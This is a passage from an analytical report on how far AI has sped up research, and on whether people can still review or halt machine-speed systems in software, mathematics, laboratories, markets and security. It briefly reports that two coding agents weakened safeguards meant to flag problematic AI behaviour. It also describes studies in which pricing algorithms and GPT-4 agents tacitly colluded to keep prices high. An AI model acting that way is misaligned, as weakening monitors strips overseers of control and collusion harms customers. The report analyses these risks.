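| Field | Benchmark progress, including all developers' models | 1.4 | METR |

The largest figure in the table is near the bottom, so the speed-ups do not consistently shrink from task to field. But the rows differ in more than the level they measure. The trials used tools from 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's staff were using the newest models in 2026. Benchmark progress also comes partly from additional computing power, and benchmarks cover the well-specified tasks at which AI improves fastest. The comparison with the fewest such differences is within Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, where most of the gain disappeared between writing the code and releasing it.

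Nobody has measured how much AI alone has sped up AI research as a whole, which is the figure that matters most for self-acceleration. No experiment can compare the field with a copy of itself that doesn't use AI. So far, the evidence supports a substantial speed-up at the leading laboratories, probably less than twofold from AI alone.

### Who reads the extra work

At the firm He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer, and they were longer. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share on which people left written comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that received automated review rose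 from 19% to 84%.

So far, this does not seem to have done the firm much harm. Its engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not increase noticeably after AI-written changes. But these are rough measures, and a slow decline in quality could take longer to show. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites less reassuring data from a larger panel of 22,000 developers, compiled by the analytics company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the gains.

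Human review has similarly declined in AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. For "fleet operators", who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The low overall rate may therefore come largely from a few very productive people, who may also be furthest ahead in automating research.

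Most developers already use some AI in code review, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using more of it removes the problem of having too much code to review. Between 13% and 23% of the developers surveyed let AI write review comments on its own. Many others spent time checking whether the AI's comments were right, which is itself a kind of review.

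People at firms like these probably can't read every code change any more, so it matters a great deal which ones they choose to read. A faulty change to a training run or a monitoring system can affect every later model or hide other faults, while a faulty button leads to some complaints. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A firm could reserve human review for changes to training runs and monitoring systems and let most other code through automatically, but it would first have to identify those changes reliably among thousands of others. A quarter of the developers in the *Level Up!* survey already use AI to decide which changes deserve their attention.

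## How much AI has sped up mathematics and laboratory science

Unlike most programmers, mathematicians can avoid the review problem by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, so nobody has to choose which steps to read. Chemists have to make and measure a new compound to confirm that they have found it, and drug companies have to wait while patients take a drug to show that it works. These differences in how results are checked explain much of how far AI has sped up each field.

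### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that this can happen to a fluid under a smooth outside force, which settled one of the Millennium Prize problems.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. The agents had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

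OpenAI's staff steered the search for the proof, though no person wrote it. They chose the Millennium Prize problems after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered the Euler question in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and share them. The group that found the proof had received this help. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's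 mathematicians.

Other people may have contributed indirectly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI took on the problem after learning about a method he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI accepts that the rumour concerned their work but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out.

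Dividing 90 years by 88 hours gives a speed-up of about 9,000 times, but this figure is a poor measure of how much AI sped up the work. Few mathematicians worked on the problem at any one time, and the agents could use what those mathematicians had published. The agents also did far more than 88 hours of work in total. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. A fair comparison would need a similar team that started in the same week without AI.

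### The enormous theorem in 24 days

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem that lists every finite simple group. These are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the computer-checked version, which is 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

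*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors and shows the detailed blueprint that the team gave the agents at the start, which drew on 139 papers and books. The work exposed 34 notable places where the published argument needed changes. The most serious was a false step in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the group theorists Lyons and Solomon helped repair it with a new theorem that built on Solomon's 1976 work.

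The agents were translating an existing proof, so their 24 days should be compared with the time other translations took, not with the decades it took to discover the theorem. Lean's main library of mathematics, mathlib, has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write, according to a maintainer quoted on the link blog skybrian. Axiom's agents averaged 1.8 million lines a day, about as much as mathlib's contributors wrote in seven years. Lines are a poor measure, because clumsy proofs are longer and mathlib's contributors write for reuse. But nine days later Axiom released a reusable library too, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

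### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

No mathematician can personally verify every result they rely on, so they tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and explains that Lean relieves it. Reading everything the agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes proof would take one person more than 3,000 working years, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Nobody needs to read it all, because the computer checks the finished proof regardless of how the agents reached it.

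People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. If the definition of a simple group contained a mistake, Lean would correctly verify a proof about something else. This check is manageable because the definitions and the final statement are far shorter than the proof. AI-written Lean also requires ordinary security precautions, because malicious Lean code can run any command on a computer, so the mathlib maintainer ran one such project in a sandbox, cut off from the rest of the machine.

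Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it, so mathematicians may accumulate many results that they know are true but cannot explain. This would change their profession a great deal but affect technology less. As the mathematics magazine Plus points out, the Navier–Stokes result does not affect the practical uses of the equations, so aircraft and weather forecasts are as reliable as before. Cryptography is an important exception, because a better way to factor large numbers can weaken codes that people already use.

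### How a self-driving laboratory works

A computer cannot check a laboratory result by logic alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, carries out and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set domain. King's own robots, Adam and Eve, were early examples. Adam tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve screened potential drugs.

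Suppose a chemist wants the mixture of five ingredients that glows most brightly. The laboratory first tests a few mixtures. A statistical model then predicts the brightness of every untested mixture and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A program picks the next mixture to test, either because its predicted brightness is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. Robots make the mixture and measure its brightness, the result goes back into the model, and the cycle repeats. The process can run without a general-purpose AI model or any goal beyond brightness.

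Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much work this saves. Their acceleration factor is

AF = n_ref / n_AL,

where n_AL is the number of experiments the self-driving laboratory needs to reach a given result and n_ref is the number that some reference method needs. The median in published studies was 6.

The reference method is usually random choice, which is easy to beat. If only one mixture in a hundred is good enough, a random search has an even chance of finding one after n experiments when

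0.99ⁿ = 1/2,

which gives n ≈ 69. A laboratory with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12. But chemists don't choose at random. If an experienced chemist would have needed 24 experiments, the saving is only twofold. Adesiji and colleagues also found that only 40% of 111 studies of self-driving laboratories had measured their performance at all, and that most of the measurements replayed old data instead of running new experiments.

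The factor doesn't count the time robots save by working faster and overnight, so the total gain can be much larger. Human Progress reposts a report that one laboratory learned more about catalytic reactions in five days than researchers typically learn in six months, a speed-up of about 36 times. The report also says most such laboratories are custom-built and run experiments that are fairly easy to automate.

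### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

General-purpose models can now replace the statistical model. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein. They used cell-free synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software rejected any that the robots could not make, and the robots tested the rest and returned the results.

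Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report testing 29,527 different mixtures for making a protein, in six rounds over six months. In small tubes, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. In the smaller wells of the robots' plates, the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached it.

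People prepared and loaded the chemicals and changed the experiment as it went along. Early results varied too much between identical mixtures, so staff reformulated several ingredients. After the third round, they switched to a better DNA template and improved how they prepared the cell contents. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but the experiment cannot show how much of the jump came from the model. OpenAI says in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the method still needed human oversight and that nobody had yet shown it would work for other proteins.

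Each reaction took about 20 hours, but the average round took a month, so most of the time went on other work, such as running hundreds of plates, obtaining new ingredients and fixing the procedure. Better organisation could shorten these steps, but six rounds of 20-hour reactions would still take at least five days, however quickly a model generated the next mixture.

### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had the more ambitious aim of making materials that existed only as predictions. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. An algorithm determines from the X-ray pattern whether the target has formed and, if it hasn't, changes the recipe. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Chemistry World gives the rate as 21 experiments a day.

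*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. The predictions assumed that each element in a crystal occupies its own positions. In real materials, similar elements often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. Leeman and colleagues thought this disorder explained about two-thirds of the claimed successes. Ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, so an algorithm that tests only for its target may report a match when a known material would fit just as well.

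Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the project, replied that its purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat reported that he conceded a person could analyse the samples better. In *Author Correction* (January 2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 successes and finding the other four inconclusive. The correction supports the robots' chemistry more strongly than the claim that they discovered new materials. Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, says only that some of the compounds may be new.

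The experiments took 17 days, and the correction appeared almost 26 months after the original paper. Meanwhile, another system had made the same error. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) found that Microsoft's MatterGen had also presented a known disordered material as a new one.

Predicting new materials is much faster than making them, even in an automated lab. Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. Making them all at the rate originally claimed for A-Lab would take about 2,500 years. Many more robots would shorten this, but chemists would still have to decide which predictions were worth testing.

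### Teams of agents that propose experiments

Some biologists now use teams of specialised AI agents to help decide what to test. King describes Google's Co-Scientist as a system in which several agents generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. In its best-known trial, it took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA move between species of bacteria. A team led by José Penadés at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after about a decade of research but had not yet published it. However, an earlier paper by the team contained an important clue, and the team had spent most of the decade on experiments that Co-Scientist did not do.

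Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle. Some of its agents read the literature and propose treatments, and another analyses the data. In *Robin: A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (2025), Ghareeb and colleagues used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped retinal cells clear debris in the laboratory. The project took about two and a half months from the first idea to a paper. People carried out the experiments, and a drug that works in cells may not work in patients.

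AlphaFold, a narrow AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, has a database covering more than 200 million of them. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. Nobody assigned the program at random, so these researchers may have been more productive anyway. Still, a good prediction can help a biologist interpret an experiment, so the predictions seem to have increased the demand for laboratory work instead of replacing it.

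### One drug, stage by stage

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is among the clearest tests of AI in medicine. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that the steps from choosing the protein to choosing a molecule for further development took roughly 18 months. These steps often take several years.

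The later stages were closer to the norm. Insilico had its molecule by early 2021, but the results of the first trial in patients with the disease did not appear in a journal until June 2025. In the trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 patients, so larger and longer trials are needed before anyone can be confident that the drug works.

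AI cannot make a 12-week course of treatment finish sooner. If discovery normally takes four years and everything afterwards takes eight, cutting discovery to 18 months reduces the total from 12 years to nine and a half. Discovery becomes 2.7 times as fast, but the whole project becomes less than 1.3 times as fast. AI could help more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, since a company would then run fewer trials for each success, but one promising drug is not enough evidence that AI can do this.

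### Science as a whole

The broadest study of AI's effect on science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

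Threefold output doesn't show that AI has made science three times faster, because ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may be more likely to adopt AI and would have published more than others even without it. Papers are also an uncertain measure of discovery. The narrowing of research is more informative. Hao and colleagues find that AI draws research towards subjects that already have plenty of data. Each scientist gains by choosing subjects where the tools work best, so other subjects are neglected without anyone deciding that they matter less.

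*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) gave more exact figures, but in May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported that a company introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Readers had wanted this kind of experiment, and few of them could check whether it had happened. Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers reported it before MIT made its statement.

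### Which fields could outrun review

Mathematical results already appear faster than people can read them, though not faster than computers can check them. Algorithms, software and cryptography are the fields where results are most likely to affect other people before reviewers can catch up, because a computer can test a result and others can use it immediately.

In chemistry and biology, AI can produce claims faster than people can test them, as A-Lab's critics found. This can waste money and fill journals with errors, but a false claim about a crystal doesn't produce a new material, and a new drug still has to pass clinical trials.

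Some of these delays are more likely to last than others. Governments cannot shorten a 20-hour reaction by changing the law, but they can shorten the trials they require, and they may want to if a rival country approves drugs faster.

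## Whether people can intervene when machines react to machines: trading and software security

When a chemical reaction takes 20 hours, people have that long to change their minds, but share trading has almost no such delays. For about two decades, trading programs have reacted to one another faster than people can follow, so markets provide the longest record of narrow systems interacting at machine speed and of people trying to regain control.

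### Tight coupling

*Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, explains why some systems fail faster than their operators can respond. Perrow looked at two properties of systems, complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. When a system is tightly coupled, each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack to stop or try something else.

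A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a department can postpone a class if the lecturer falls ill. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected such systems to have an occasional serious accident however careful their staff were. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, though they may be rare. He also warned that safety devices can add complexity.

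In electronic markets, thousands of firms' programs respond to the same prices, nobody designed the system as a whole, and a trade takes a fraction of a second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the firm widely reported to be the seller said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

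The firm left the sale to a program set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same firm, which people had partly handled, had taken five hours. This account comes from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the joint report of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

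| Time in New York | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, are among the buyers. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The index falls another 1.7%. |
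| 2:45:28 | Standing orders to buy E-minis have shrunk to $58 million, from $6 billion that morning. The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The selling program stops. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop. |

The selling program sold more contracts when trading was heavy, as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts are traded in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though investors who want to keep the contracts have bought no more than before.

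In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade made in regular hours on the day of the crash and the three days before, across more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders, which together did about a third of all trading. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once on any of the four days, so it could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. During the crash, the traders' programs bought and sold in response to price changes in the same way as before, and the market collapsed because that behaviour could not cope with such a large and rapid sale.

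The regulators' account may be incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market and alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. His conduct doesn't change the main point, since he used software to carry out his instructions.

Ordinary shares were hit harder than the E-mini. Many firms' programs switched off automatically when prices moved too sharply, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. As FOW describes, some went back to trading by hand and could manage only a few shares, while others stopped buying altogether. Each shutdown was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares sold for a cent. This fits Perrow's argument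 that safety devices can make accidents worse.

After the market closed, the exchanges and their regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. They did not cancel trades below that threshold, so an investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price could not recover the loss that way.

Nobody intervened by hand at the critical moment. A computer triggered the pause, and five seconds is too short for a trader to understand a crash and decide what to do. People exercised control before the crash, when the exchange's staff chose the rule for pausing, and after it, when officials cancelled trades. This fits Drexler's distinction between tactical decisions, which people hand to machines, and strategic ones, which they can make slowly.

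### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American broker, had made no such rule for the part of its system that failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes two technical mistakes, made seven years apart, and a lack of controls that could have caught them. In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares it bought to determine when to stop, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not test the old function again.

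When the market opened, customers' orders set off the old function. Knight had 212 small orders to fill. Its system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and left the firm with about $6.65 billion of shares it had bought or sold by mistake. Knight lost more than $460 million on them:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute.

This average spreads the final loss evenly over the 45 minutes, but it gives an idea of how much a delay cost. At that rate, a manager who took ten minutes to consult colleagues would have added over $100 million to the loss.

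Staff had a chance to catch the problem. From 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, so staff did not generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions piling up but could not tell where they came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

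Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account that was collecting the unwanted shares, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The mistaken positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have ended the episode almost as soon as it began.

Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, so most of the loss stood, and within a year Knight had merged with another firm. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and criticised it for responding too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, for example, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. It changed the system responsible without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

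### Whether circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced one for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. They later replaced it with price bands that block trades outside a set range.

The five-second pause of 2010 is the best-known evidence that halts can work. Prices steadied immediately afterwards. They might have done so anyway, but the selling program's trades make that less likely. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. If it completed its order, it sold the other 40,000 in the five and a half minutes after the pause, almost three times as fast, while the price was rising. The pause apparently gave buyers' programs time to return, and the market could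 then absorb the sales.

China had a very different experience in January 2016 with a new rule that halted the whole stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, investors reached the first limit within a quarter of an hour and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four days in force. An investor who sees the market down 4% and expects a halt at 5% has a reason to sell at once, to avoid being locked in. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing built a model in which this effect makes the market more likely to reach the limit. China's two limits were also unusually close together and close to ordinary daily movements.

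American limits are wider, at 7%, 13% and 20%. The 7% limit halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Prices ended well down on each of those days but never reached the 13% limit. A halt can help when prices fall because buyers have briefly disappeared, but not much when investors have good reason to think that companies are worth less.

All these halts depend on an exchange that can stop everyone at once and a record that shows who traded what. Exchanges can also undo a trade by reversing its entry in that record. Few other tightly coupled systems can be stopped all at once or have their actions undone this way.

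### Prices that stay high without a crash

Circuit breakers do not catch a price that rises slowly over a year. Economists worry that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high even if their owners never tell them to and the programs never communicate. The sellers in Anthropic's experiment did something similar when they matched one another's prices to the penny. Competition law mostly punishes agreements between firms, so it is hard to apply when the firms have not made one.

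Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested the idea by simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, p), the long-run profit it expects from charging price p after both firms charged the prices s in the last round. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

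Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over all the prices p′ that the program could charge next. α sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and δ is the weight on future profit. The programs start with no information about the market or their rival, so they try prices at random and gradually settle on those with the highest estimates.

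Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they price like a single monopolist. With two firms, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. In their main example, a monopoly would earn about half as much again as competing firms, so a Δ of 0.8 means roughly 40% more profit. In one representative setting, Δ fell from 0.85 with two firms to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

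The programs had also learned to punish each other for price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then returned to the old level over the next several rounds. This made undercutting unprofitable. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price a day, 400,000 rounds would take more than a thousand years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have to cope with rivals that differed from the simulated ones.

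Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied a real market, German petrol stations, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (first version 2020). Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017, but no record shows which of them bought it. So Assad and colleagues looked for stations that suddenly began to change their prices more often, in smaller steps, or faster in response to rivals. To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, they used each brand's overall adoption decisions, which do not depend on conditions at any one station.

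In that first version, adoption raised margins by an average of 9% among stations with local competitors and had no effect on stations without any. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began only about a year after both adopted, which suggests that the programs took time to learn. The main weakness is that Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software and could not see how it worked.

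Drivers would find such a change hard to notice. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 28% higher margin adds just over 2 cents, or 1.6% of the price. Assad and colleagues could detect it because German stations must report every price change to the authorities. Those reports are public, so stations' pricing programs may also use them to track competitors' prices.

Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for itself, but could not communicate with its rival. The copies soon settled on prices above the competitive level, though their instructions never mentioned collusion. In some runs, the researchers told the copies to avoid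 anything that would undermine profitability. In others, they reminded the copies that undercutting a rival usually brings in more sales. Prices were high in both cases, but higher in the first, where the copies' notes also expressed more concern about starting a price war.

A firm could therefore unknowingly raise its customers' prices by choosing one ordinary phrase over another. This would be a passive loss of control, like the price-matching in Anthropic's experiment.

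### Warnings about AI agents in markets

Financial authorities have begun to consider what more capable trading systems might do. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on the same few AI models could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also said that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, or collude without its human manager intending or knowing it. The committee described these as possibilities and did not report that they had happened.

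In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI's use in finance and lacked good data. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen and called for stress tests designed around an AI-driven market shock. Such tests could show in advance whether many firms' systems would sell at the same time. They would be less useful against slow price rises, where the harm appears only when somebody compares prices over months.

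### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In software security, machines can speed up the discovery of flaws more than people can speed up repairs. Suppose a project's volunteers can repair ten serious flaws a month and outsiders report eight. If AI triples the reports to 24 and doubles the number the volunteers can repair to 20, they fall behind by four flaws a month.

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had an emergency of this kind in October 2026. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but PHP's maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another team at the security company Calif used AI to help show that attackers could exploit two flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. The PHP Foundation rated both critical in *Today's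 PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) because they could let a stranger run code on a server. The pair became known as PHP2Shell.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did. But a small group of maintainers already knew of one bug, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), so AI's contribution was partly to show that an old bug was dangerous. This is worrying because every large program has a list of known faults that somebody once judged harmless.

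The repair was slow at first and then rushed. The foundation attributed months of delay on one flaw to a shortage of specialists and its habit of deciding by consensus (EconoTimes, *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak*, 2026). On 20 October the PHP team gave users a day's notice of the fixes and reserved the right to publish sooner if details became public (Redmond, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, 2026). The flaws' official identifiers then leaked, and the team brought the release forward. By then, security companies had seen attempted attacks (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026).

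Nobody could pause the whole web, as an exchange pauses trading, while website operators installed the fixes. Each operator had to act separately, and many took their sites offline until they had. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that these shutdowns were precautions, not evidence of break-ins, and that AI also helped defenders test the fixes. If attackers had stolen data, nobody could have reversed the theft the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

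Other reporting does not support Ferreira's headline that the attack "ravages servers". SC Media UK found by 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, with no reports of mass exploitation, and Whittaker concluded that defenders had largely averted a wave of hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small amount of damage cannot settle this, because we would expect it after either a false alarm or a successful defence.

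Somebody made a third flaw public two days after the patches for the first two came out, and it was still awaiting a fix on 19 November, four weeks later, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026). The foundation is changing how it makes security decisions and asking organisations that depend on PHP to provide steady funding. More specialists would ease the worst bottleneck, but website operators would still have to install every fix.

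### The outages of November 2026

Hurried repairs can cause failures too. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected that AI had caused these failures.

The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. Organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, which can itself cause glitches. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching, which was the only official link between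 AI and the outages. One confirmed case does not show that AI-driven patching has made outages more common.

But it could. One cause of Knight's loss was that nobody checked a technician's installation of new code, and an organisation that must install ten urgent updates a week has less time for checks than one that installs a single update a month. The usual safeguard is to install an update on a few machines first and wait to see whether anything breaks. The other machines still have the flaw during that wait, so waiting becomes riskier as attackers get faster at exploiting newly published flaws.

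## Whether automated biology could release changes that cannot be recalled

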